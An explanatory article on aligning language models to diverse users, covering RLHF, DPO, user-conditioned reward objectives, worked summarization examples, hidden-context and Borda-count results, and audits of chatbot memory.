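# Aligning AI to Different Users: Objectives That Depend on the User, and Their Fairness

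## How AI systems learn from preferences, and where the user comes in

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model toward the answers that people judge to be better. A language model is a program that produces text, and companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on top of one. After its first round of training, on a very large amount of web text, the model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with text about gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Further training, first on examples of good answers and then on human judgments,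 turns such a model into an assistant.

People disagree, however, about what makes a good answer, including how long it should be and whether a warning is helpful or patronizing. Personalized alignment is the attempt to make a system's behavior depend on who is asking. The ordinary method, described next, does not take the user's identity into account.

### Prompts, responses, policies and rewards

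A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the text the user gets back. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. A language model is a policy, so a user who asks twice for a summary of the same report may get two different summaries. A reward r(x, y) is a number for how good y is as a response to x.

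Lambert illustrates the last two terms with a thermostat. Its policy turns a temperature reading into a decision to switch the heater on or off, and its reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody can write a similar one-line rule for rewarding a good summary, so developers estimate that reward from people's choices.

### From choices to a reward

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore show a judge two responses to the same prompt and record which one the judge picks. To get from these picks to a reward they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which gives the probability that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂:

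P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If y₁'s reward is one point higher, it is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. The model treats choices as noisy, so a judge sometimes picks the response with the lower reward, but less often as the gap widens. Adding ten points to every response's reward changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

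A reward model is a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. They train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all the comparisons, the quantity

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen response one point below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the right order.

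### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy using scores from the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used, with small changes, for the first ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors and began by training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.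 They even preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

The last step needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, and a policy that pursues the score without limit will drift to responses that the reward model overrates. It may also collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before this step, the reference policy π_ref, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. For each prompt, the training maximizes

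(average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favors responses that the old one rarely gave. The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

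This trade-off has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference policy gives them equally often, and one has a reward one point higher. With β at 4, the trained policy gives the higher-reward response 56% of the time. This rises to 73% with β at 1 and 98% with β at 0.25, so a small gap in reward can make the policy give the higher-reward response almost every time.

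### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious, since it involves several models and a reinforcement learning loop in which the policy must keep generating text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. They read the solution above backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best:

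r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z(x), because computing it means summing over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response under the new policy and the reference policy:

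−log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at summarization and dialogue. Both methods are still in use, though Lambert finds that reinforcement learning still outperforms simpler alternatives, even though it requires more resources.

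Developers now use preference methods alongside reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the correct answer is the same for every user. Preference training covers style and other qualities that no program can check, and differences between users matter most for these qualities.

### One reward for everybody

Neither the reward r(x, y) nor the policy π(y | x) takes the user as an input. RLHF and DPO both pool the choices of all their judges and fit one reward to them, RLHF explicitly and DPO implicitly. This assumes that a single reward function describes the interests of the whole population, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call the preference homogeneity assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

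It fails even in ordinary cases, such as when an expert and a beginner ask the same question, an example from *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the question is what inflation is, and the two candidate answers are a plain one about the price of bread and a technical one about price indices. School students prefer the plain answer and economists the technical one, each by two points of reward, so each group picks its favorite 88% of the time. If half the judges come from each group, the pooled choices split evenly, and the fitted reward model scores the two answers equally, although both groups have a clear preference.

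When the mix is uneven, with 70% students, the plain answer wins 65% of the pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.63 points. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives the plain answer more than 99% of the time, even to economists. More data would not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce the choices of a mixed population, even when each person follows such a model exactly.

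An economist can write "I have a doctorate in this" in the prompt, x. Even a shared policy, one that responds to a given prompt in the same way whoever asks, can then use that information. But most prompts leave it out. The remedy in the literature is to give the reward a third argument, the user, and to let the policy depend on the user signal, which is what the system observes about that person. Such a policy is called a conditioned policy. Since one person rarely supplies enough feedback to learn from, researchers often sort people into user types, groups whose members share a reward function. They can then write the goal of alignment as an average over the types.

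### What a user is like, what a user prefers, and what is good for a user

An AI system can have accurate evidence of what a user does and still draw the wrong conclusion about what he wants. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), a product announcement from Google, gives the example of a man who appears in hundreds of photographs at a golf course. Gemini might assume that he loves golf, when in fact he loves his son and goes there for him.

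Product descriptions tend to treat facts about a user as preferences. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, counts three things as preferences: an instruction about how to respond, a constraint such as being vegetarian, and the fact of living near San Francisco. The instruction states a preference, but the user's location is a fact that is relevant to restaurant suggestions only if we assume the user wants to eat nearby. That assumption is usually safe. It is much less safe to infer from someone's age or education what kind of explanation they want.

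A user's choices are an imperfect guide to what is good for them. Someone who describes a worrying symptom may prefer the more reassuring of two replies, even though they would be better off seeing a doctor. The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish what the user prefers from what is good for them, because the data contain only the user's pick. A system fitted perfectly to this user's choices would reassure them. Xie and colleagues caution that not every kind of personalization benefits the individual user.

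### How assistants now store information about users

Current assistants learn about a user from standing instructions, past conversations and connected accounts. In ChatGPT, users can write custom instructions about what the system should know and how it should respond. As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources, depending on plan and region. Saved memories, introduced in 2024, are a list of separate items, while the newer system summarizes many chats in the background and updates the summary over time. Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this is on by default for personal accounts. Claude doesn't save health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user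 opts in, which also limits how much a stored political leaning can affect an answer. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as a reason to opt in, since it matters for recipes. Gemini can read a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data only after the user connects them, and Google also lets users turn personalization off for a single chat. All three companies let users inspect or correct at least part of what the assistant has stored.

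Little of this stored material comes from a request to remember something. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people in the United States and Europe, who had obtained their chat records under European data protection law and donated them. The researchers searched the user message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". They found a request for 84 entries, or 4%, and the system had created the rest unasked. A word search can miss unusual phrasing, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a later audit of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, allowed for misspellings and several languages and still found no request behind more than 95% of memory entries. Both studies concern the older saved memories, and the newer system depends even less on explicit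 requests.

OpenAI's documentation describes ChatGPT saving details without being asked, so the 96% is consistent with it. But OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information, and Dash and colleagues classed 7% of entries as belonging to the specially protected categories of European law, most often health. They also found that 35% of participants had health information in memory. These shares are approximate, because a language model classified the entries and its labels matched those of human annotators in 74% of the cases they checked. By the same method, 28% of entries held personal data of some kind and 52% held psychological information, such as a fear of failure in major career decisions. That entry indicates something about the person's state of mind, but an assistant would still have to infer whether they would prefer encouragement or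 a blunt assessment when they next ask about a job.

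## The objective: an average over user types

A training goal that depends on the user has to specify what each type of user wants and how to combine those wants into one quantity. Researchers usually score each response by the preferences of the person who receives it, then average the scores across people. From this average they can work out the best policy when the system has exact information about a user's type, no information, or only a hint, such as a memory entry about a fear of failure.

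### Preference weights

Learning a separate reward function for every type from scratch would take a great deal of data. Researchers therefore often build all the reward functions from the same ingredients and let only the proportions vary. A reward feature, r_k(x, y), is one measurable quality of a response, such as brevity or caution. A preference weight, w_k(u), is how much users of type u care about that quality. The reward of response y for a user of type u is the weighted sum

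r(x, y, u) = Σ_k w_k(u) r_k(x, y)

Weights can be negative. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants less wordy answers, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity. Suppose a full answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a compact one scores 60 and 30. The weighted total is 20 for the full answer and 30 for the compact one, so this user would prefer the compact answer even though it is less helpful. A user with no weight on verbosity would prefer the full one.

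Wang and colleagues chose their features in advance. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead learned them from many people's comparisons, because people often cannot explain why they prefer one answer to another. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the weighted sum the standard model in work on personalization. A weighted sum restricts what a reward can express. For example, no weighting of length and caution can represent someone who wants warnings in long answers but not in short ones, unless the combination is itself a feature.

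### The objective, term by term

The full objective is

J(π) = Σ_u p(u) × E_u[ Σ_k w_k(u) r_k(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) ]

The objective is easiest to read from the inside out. A user of type u sends a prompt x, and the system also observes a user signal z. The policy draws a response y with probability π(y | x, z). The sum over k is the response's value to that user, and the penalty is the same as in ordinary RLHF. E_u averages over the prompts and signals that come from users of type u, and over the responses they get. The outer sum averages over the types, where p(u) is the population weight of type u. This weight can be the type's share of users or a number the developer sets.

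Preference weights and population weights are easy to confuse. A preference weight is how much a user cares about a quality such as brevity. If users of type u cared twice as much about brevity, the best answer for them would be shorter, even if there were no other users. A population weight is how much a type counts relative to the others. It matters only when the system has to compromise between types, which is why some formulations leave it out. Xie and colleagues define the goal as a separate maximization for each user, with no averaging, which is possible only if the system can tell users apart. Shirali and colleagues study a single policy for everyone, so the average is central to their problem.

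The types need not form a short list. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) covers populations with a finite number of types, populations whose preference weights vary continuously, and simulated students who each combine a few common traits. When the weights vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum over u, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

### The best policy for a given signal

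The policy depends on x and z but never directly on u. Two users who send the same prompt and show the same signal therefore get responses from the same distribution, whatever their types. So one can maximize the objective separately for each combination of prompt and signal. Within one combination, all that matters about a response is its average reward among the users who could be behind it:

r̄(x, y, z) = Σ_u P(u | x, z) r(x, y, u)

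P(u | x, z) is the probability that a user who sends this prompt and shows this signal is of type u. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(u) times the probability that a user of type u would produce x and z. (If the developer has set p(u) deliberately, it is a weighted share instead of a true probability, and the algebra is the same.) What remains is to maximize the average of r̄ minus β times the divergence. This is the ordinary RLHF problem with r̄ in place of r, so it has the same solution:

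π*(y | x, z) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r̄(x, y, z) / β) / Z(x, z)

Since every reward is a weighted sum of the same features, r̄ is one too, and its weights are the averages of the candidates' preference weights. When the system cannot identify a user, it in effect assumes they have average tastes, which may not match any candidate's. If half the candidates love long answers and half hate them just as much, the system treats the user as indifferent to length.

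If the signal reveals nothing, P(u | x, z) equals p(u), and r̄ is the average reward over the whole population, so the result is the best shared policy. If the signal reveals the type exactly, r̄ is the user's own reward and p(u) disappears from the formula. Tripling one type's contribution to the objective then does not change which policy is best for that type. In practice, population weights still matter somewhat, because one model with limited parameters has to serve all the types, and training will fit the heavily weighted ones more closely.

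Most real signals lie between these extremes. The system then averages over the users who look alike to it, in proportion to how common each type is among them. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a conversation. Its system starts with a probability for each type and, after every reply from the user, multiplies it by how likely that type was to reply that way. It then scores its next response by the average reward under the updated probabilities. The conversation matters only through these probabilities, at least when the types capture everything relevant about the user. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) proves a result of this kind for an algorithm that interacts repeatedly with users of unknown type. In a conversation, a question can also be worth asking for what the answer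 reveals about the user, which the formula for a single response leaves out.

The prompt also gives information about the user's type. People who like short summaries are more likely to write "in two lines", so the distribution of types given the prompt, P(u | x), differs from the population distribution, p(u), even if the system keeps no profile or history. Averaging over the whole population, as Shirali and colleagues do, is exact only if all types are equally likely to send the prompt. Otherwise, the best shared policy averages over the users who send it.

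### A worked example with three types

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the shared policy with a summarization task. Users of type A strongly favor long summaries, those of type B strongly favor short ones, and those of type C slightly prefer medium ones. The rewards are:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are also preference weights if the three features are "is short", "is medium" and "is long", each equal to 1 or 0. Suppose the user types are equally common, the reference policy produces each length a third of the time, and β is 1.

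The average rewards are 1.33 for short, 1 for medium and 1.33 for long. Their exponentials are 3.79, 2.72 and 3.79. Dividing each by their total gives the shared policy, which produces short summaries 37% of the time, medium ones 26% and long ones 37%. This policy stays close to the reference policy because A's and B's strong preferences largely cancel. A user of type A gets an expected reward of 0.26 × 1 + 0.37 × 4, or about 1.74. Type B also gets 1.74, and type C gets 0.26.

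All three types are better off if the system can see each user's type, which is the basic reason for conditioning on the user. For type A, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 54.6, so A gets a long summary 94% of the time and an expected reward of 3.79. Type B gets a short summary equally often, with the same expected reward. Type C gets a medium summary 58% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.58. With the penalty subtracted, each type still gains, and the average over the types rises from 1.23 to 2.13.

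The population weights affect only the shared policy. If half the users were type A and a quarter each were types B and C, the shared policy would produce long summaries 58% of the time. A's expected reward would rise to 2.52 and B's would fall to 1.06. With the types visible, A and B would still get 3.79 each, and C would still get 0.58.

Suppose instead that the signal is partial and shows only whether a user is of type A. For B and C together, the average rewards are 2 for short, 1 for medium and 0 for long, and the best policy gives all of them a short summary 67% of the time. The expected rewards under the three levels of information are:

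| What the system observes | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| Whether the user is type A | 3.79 | 2.91 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| The exact type | 3.79 | 3.79 | 0.58 | 2.72 |

The partial signal raises the average greatly but leaves type C slightly worse off than under the shared policy. Once A is no longer in the average, B's strong preference for short summaries outweighs C's mild preference for medium ones.

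A conversation can supply the missing information. Suppose the assistant writes a long summary and the user asks for a shorter one. Suppose also that 5% of type A users would ask for this, along with 80% of type B and 40% of type C. If the system started with equal probabilities for the three types, it should now assign 4% to A, 64% to B and 32% to C. The average rewards become 2.56, 1 and 0.16, and the next summary has a 77% probability of being short.

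### Why more information helps on average

The averages in the table rise with each improvement in the signal, and this holds generally for the average of reward minus penalty. A system that receives a signal can ignore it and follow the shared policy, so its best policy cannot do worse.

Barreto and colleagues describe this as a game. A player picks one of two answers and scores a point if a randomly drawn user likes it. If z̄ is the probability that a particular user prefers the first answer, and m is the average of z̄ across users, the player's best expected score is max(m, 1 − m). If the player sees the user before picking, the best expected score is the average of max(z̄, 1 − z̄), which is never lower. Suppose the users are the students and economists who disagree about how to explain inflation, in equal numbers, and each chooses their group's favorite answer 88% of the time. A player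 who picks without seeing the user satisfies 50% of them, and one who sees the user first satisfies 88%. Seeing the user doesn't improve the score if all users agree.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion about preference weights. He compares a model trained for one fixed set of weights with an idealized system that learns the weights at the time of use and picks the best available response. If different possible weights favor different responses, and the penalty on the fixed model is weak enough, the fixed model does strictly worse on average. The comparison somewhat favors the idealized system, which has no penalty and can search through every response. Gans notes that building preferences into the model can be better when there is only time to generate a few candidate responses.

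All these results assume that the system knows the reward functions and assigns the right probabilities to the types. A real system has to estimate both, and a wrong guess about someone's type can leave that person worse off than a shared policy would. So the evidence from practice is less clear than the theory. Kang reports that some studies favor personalized methods, while others find that non-personalized ones often match or beat them.

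### What the penalty does to different users

Even with a perfect signal, nobody in the example gets the maximum reward. Type A gets 3.79 out of 4, or 95%, while type C gets 58% of its maximum. C's preference is weak relative to β, so the policy stays near the reference and often produces a summary of a length that C does not want. Lowering β to 0.25 would give type C a medium summary 96% of the time, but it would also do less to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

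The reference policy matters too. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out, this kind of training can only reweight responses to which the reference policy already gives some probability. Rare responses are also hard to make common. If the reference policy produced long summaries only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly, the system would produce a long summary only 23% of the time even for a user known for certain to be of type A. Users who prefer what the reference policy already tends to produce therefore start with an advantage that knowing the user's type does not remove.

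*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) concludes that a user's true reward may be the wrong reward to use in the formula. A suitably exaggerated reward can counteract the original model's bias and serve the user better. But a very large reward pushes the policy far from the reference and can lead to incoherent text.

The penalty also qualifies the claim that every type gains from a perfect signal. A perfect signal cannot lower a type's reward minus the penalty, but it can lower the reward alone. Suppose type C shared the system with only one other type, equally common, which also wanted medium summaries but ten times as strongly. The shared policy would produce a medium summary 99% of the time. Once the system learned to tell the two types apart, C would get one only 58% of the time. Whether this would leave C worse off overall depends on how far the penalty represents a loss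 that C would notice, such as stilted text.

### The assumptions behind the result

The objective treats preferences as fixed. Wan and colleagues, for instance, assume that a user's type stays the same throughout a conversation. Xie and colleagues observe that the same person may want different things at different times, which the objective can accommodate if the prompt or the signal shows which occasion it is. Preferences that the system itself changes are harder to accommodate. A reader who gets only short summaries may lose patience with long ones, and w_k(u) then depends on the policy it is supposed to evaluate. Shirali and colleagues add that in some cases it may be questionable whether a person has a reward function at all.

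Averaging also requires the rewards of different types to be on comparable scales. Multiplying all of C's rewards by ten would make medium the most common length under the shared policy, at 88%, instead of the least common. The gains from a perfect signal depend much less on whether the scales are comparable, because each type's gain is measured on its own scale. A, B and C would all still prefer the conditioned policy even if we didn't know whether a reward of 4 means as much for A as for B.

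Finally, the objective includes only the reward to the user who asked. Suppose a type A user requests a summary of a meeting and forwards it to two colleagues of type B. Under the shared policy, each of the three readers gets an expected reward of 1.74, for a total of 5.21. A system that recognizes the sender's type will almost always write a long summary, giving the sender an expected reward of 3.79 but each colleague only 0.12. The sender does much better, but the total falls to 4.02.

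## What happens when the training data hide who preferred what

The best shared policy depends on average reward, so a developer training one has to estimate that average. Most preference datasets contain only the prompt, the two responses and the choice, with no record of who chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The judge's identity is one example. Another is the judge's instructions, if a developer asks some judges to pick the more helpful response and others the more harmless one.

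When the training data hide relevant context, such as who preferred what, RLHF and DPO rank responses by Borda count, which measures how often a response wins comparisons. However much data they are trained on, this ranking may differ from the ranking by average reward, and the response with the lowest average reward can come first.

### Why a mixed population breaks the Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. Because these gaps add up, the odds multiply. If a judge picks a long summary over a medium one at odds of 2 to 1, and a medium one over a short one at 3 to 1, the odds of long over short must be 6 to 1.

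A mixed population can break this rule even if every member obeys it. In the summarization example, suppose half the judges are type A, who strongly favor long summaries, and half are type C, who slightly prefer medium ones. Together they pick medium over short 73% of the time and long over medium 61% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry judge with those two rates would pick long over short 81% of the time. The mixed group does so only 74% of the time, because type A judges nearly always pick long and type C judges have no preference between the two. The general proof by Shirali and colleagues uses an equivalent rule about cycles of three responses.

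The problem arises because the Bradley-Terry function σ is S-shaped. A one-point gap raises the chance of picking the better response by 23 percentage points, but a three-point gap raises it by only 45, to 95%. A larger gap can add at most another 5 points. Pooled choices average these probabilities, so they understate strong preferences relative to weak ones.

### Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random user prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts. At the minimum of the training loss, the rate at which the model predicts, on average, that a response will beat its alternatives must equal the observed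 rate, which is the Borda count. Since the predicted rate rises with the response's reward, a higher Borda count requires a higher reward. Shirali and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO, where the responses with the highest Borda counts gain most in probability relative to the reference policy.

With the three types equally common, the two rankings of the summaries are opposite:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
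|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Comparing medium with short shows why. Types A and C each prefer medium by one point of reward and type B prefers short by three, so short has the higher total reward. But A and C each pick medium 73% of the time, which puts them a combined 46 percentage points above an even split, while B picks short 95% of the time, only 45 percentage points above. Medium therefore wins 50.3% of the comparisons, and by symmetry it beats long by the same margin.

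A standard reward model would score medium summaries 0.013 points higher than the others. With β at 1, the trained policy would produce the three lengths almost equally often, whereas the best shared policy produces medium summaries 26% of the time. A smaller β magnifies the error. At 0.01, the trained policy would produce a medium summary 64% of the time, while a policy trained on the true averages would almost never produce one.

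The ranking here would be better if the judges were noisier. Halving all the rewards would make their choices noisier, and medium would then win only 48% of its comparisons with short and come last on Borda count too. This happens because σ is nearly straight for small reward gaps, so choices reflect the strength of a preference more accurately.

### Middling responses, majorities and minorities

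Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average reward rank responses the same way if hidden context acts like ordinary noise that is independent and equally variable for every response. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some responses than others.

A minority with a lot at stake can then lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training removes the information. This benefits the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of users prefer a response by half a point and the other 10% find it offensive, rating it 10.5 points below the alternative. The alternative has the higher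 average reward, but the offensive response wins under Borda count, and would win even if the minority hated it a thousand times as much. The offended group would have to make up about 20% of users to change the Borda ranking, while 5% would be enough for the alternative to win on average reward.

Borda count is not the same as majority rule. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a has a reward of 10 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest. Response b has a reward of 3 for 90% of users and 1 for the others, and response c has a reward of 2 for everyone. Response a has the highest average reward, and 60% of users prefer it to both alternatives. Yet b, which few users rank last, has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of users prefer it to c.

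Giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the lower weight is a by-product of the shape of σ, not a choice the developer made.

### The choice of alternatives changes the ranking

Unlike average reward, Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes in the comparisons. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, three responses have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4 across two equally common user types. When the worst response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the best response has the highest Borda count. At 4%, the second-best response does. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct this.

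Shirali and colleagues tested how fragile such rankings are with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning as the user types, and inferred each group's rewards from how often it gave each answer. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough.

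One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, had the highest average reward. On most questions, however, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, possibly because the groups often answered alike. The 306 questions therefore show how often the ranking could depend on sampling, not how often it was wrong.

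### Average reward cannot be learned from anonymous choices

No algorithm can reliably tell from anonymous comparisons alone which response has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations choosing between responses a and b. Everyone values a at 0. In one population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, so b's average value is 1. In the other, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. If people always pick what they prefer, b wins exactly half the comparisons in both populations. An algorithm given only these choices must give the same answer for both populations, and it will be wrong for one of them.

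Noisy choices carry some information about the strength of preferences, but Shirali and colleagues show that it is not enough to rank responses by their average value to users. If everyone prefers a response by one point, it wins 73% of comparisons. If instead 1% of users prefer it by 100 points and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still one point, but the response wins only 50.5% of comparisons. As the group that cares gets smaller and its preference stronger, the data approach coin flips while the average stays the same. This construction works for any ranking of the responses, so an algorithm would have to distinguish all possible rankings using nearly identical data.

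The theorem rules out a method that works for every population, but a method that assumes something about the population could still work. Shirali and colleagues note that extra assumptions might make it possible to identify user types even from anonymous data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, relies on such assumptions to detect hidden context. Its reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response. The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They relabeled half of it with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. When they trained one version of the model on helpfulness alone, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation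 in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two together, so the method detected the conflict without labels showing which standard applied.

A system can also use the range of scores to be more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. Another version of the distributional model did so in 13% when the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The same model preferred the harmful answer in 32% of pairs when they used its average scores, so the improvement came from using the low scores.

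The method treats a person's scores for two responses as independent, which is wrong for users who like long summaries because they dislike short ones. It can show a developer that people may disagree about a response, but it does not identify those people or guarantee a correct average.

### Linking two choices by the same person

A little information about the judges allows a partial correction. Shirali and colleagues need to know only that the same person made two of the choices, not who that person is.

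DPO in effect assumes that a mixed population chooses like one person with the average reward gap. In the summary example, medium is a third of a point behind short on average. One person with that gap would pick medium 42% of the time, but the population picks it 50.3% of the time. The researchers reduce this error by adding a term for how much the gap varies between users:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ σ″(average gap) × (variance of the gap)

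Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Adding this term raises the predicted rate for medium to 49%.

We cannot calculate the variance in preferences across users from single anonymous choices. If a response wins half its comparisons, perhaps every user has a 50% chance of picking it, or perhaps half the users always pick it and half never do. We can distinguish these cases with two choices from the same person. If we could ask each person twice, with independent noise, 25% would pick the response both times in the first case and 50% in the second. In practice, the two choices can concern different prompts. The researchers train a model to predict pairs of choices by one person and calculate the variance from its predictions.

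The correction is approximate and works best when users' reward gaps are close to the average. In the summary example, it would still leave the medium option slightly ahead. In a small simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favored a compromise response, while the best shared policy did not. Adding the correction moved the DPO policy toward the best shared policy, and giving the extra term more weight than the theory recommends moved it even closer.

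### Labels from every type

With a label from every user type on every pair, a developer can train directly for average reward. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. If there are n equally common types and each follows a Bradley-Terry model, then

P(all prefer y₁, given that all agree) = σ(n × average reward gap)

This works because the probability of a unanimous choice is the product of the types' individual probabilities, and multiplying those probabilities adds the reward gaps in the exponent. In the summary example, the three types agree on medium versus short only 9% of the time. When they do, they pick short 73% of the time, which corresponds to a total gap of one point, or an average of a third of a point per type. A DPO loss with the gap multiplied by n is therefore consistent, meaning that it leads to the best shared policy given enough data.

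This approach discards the other 91% of the data. Agreement also becomes rarer as the number of types grows. Ten types with no preference between two responses would all agree in only one of every 512 comparisons, on average.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods such as DPO when there are more than three types. The theorem covers any loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the reference policy. To be consistent, such a loss must have zero average slope at the correct policy, whatever the types prefer. The proof considers populations in which all but one or two types are almost certain of their choices, so only a few patterns of disagreement can occur. The slopes for those patterns can average to zero in every such population only if each slope is zero, so disagreements cannot influence training. A developer who wants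 to use all the data has to accept an approximation or train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

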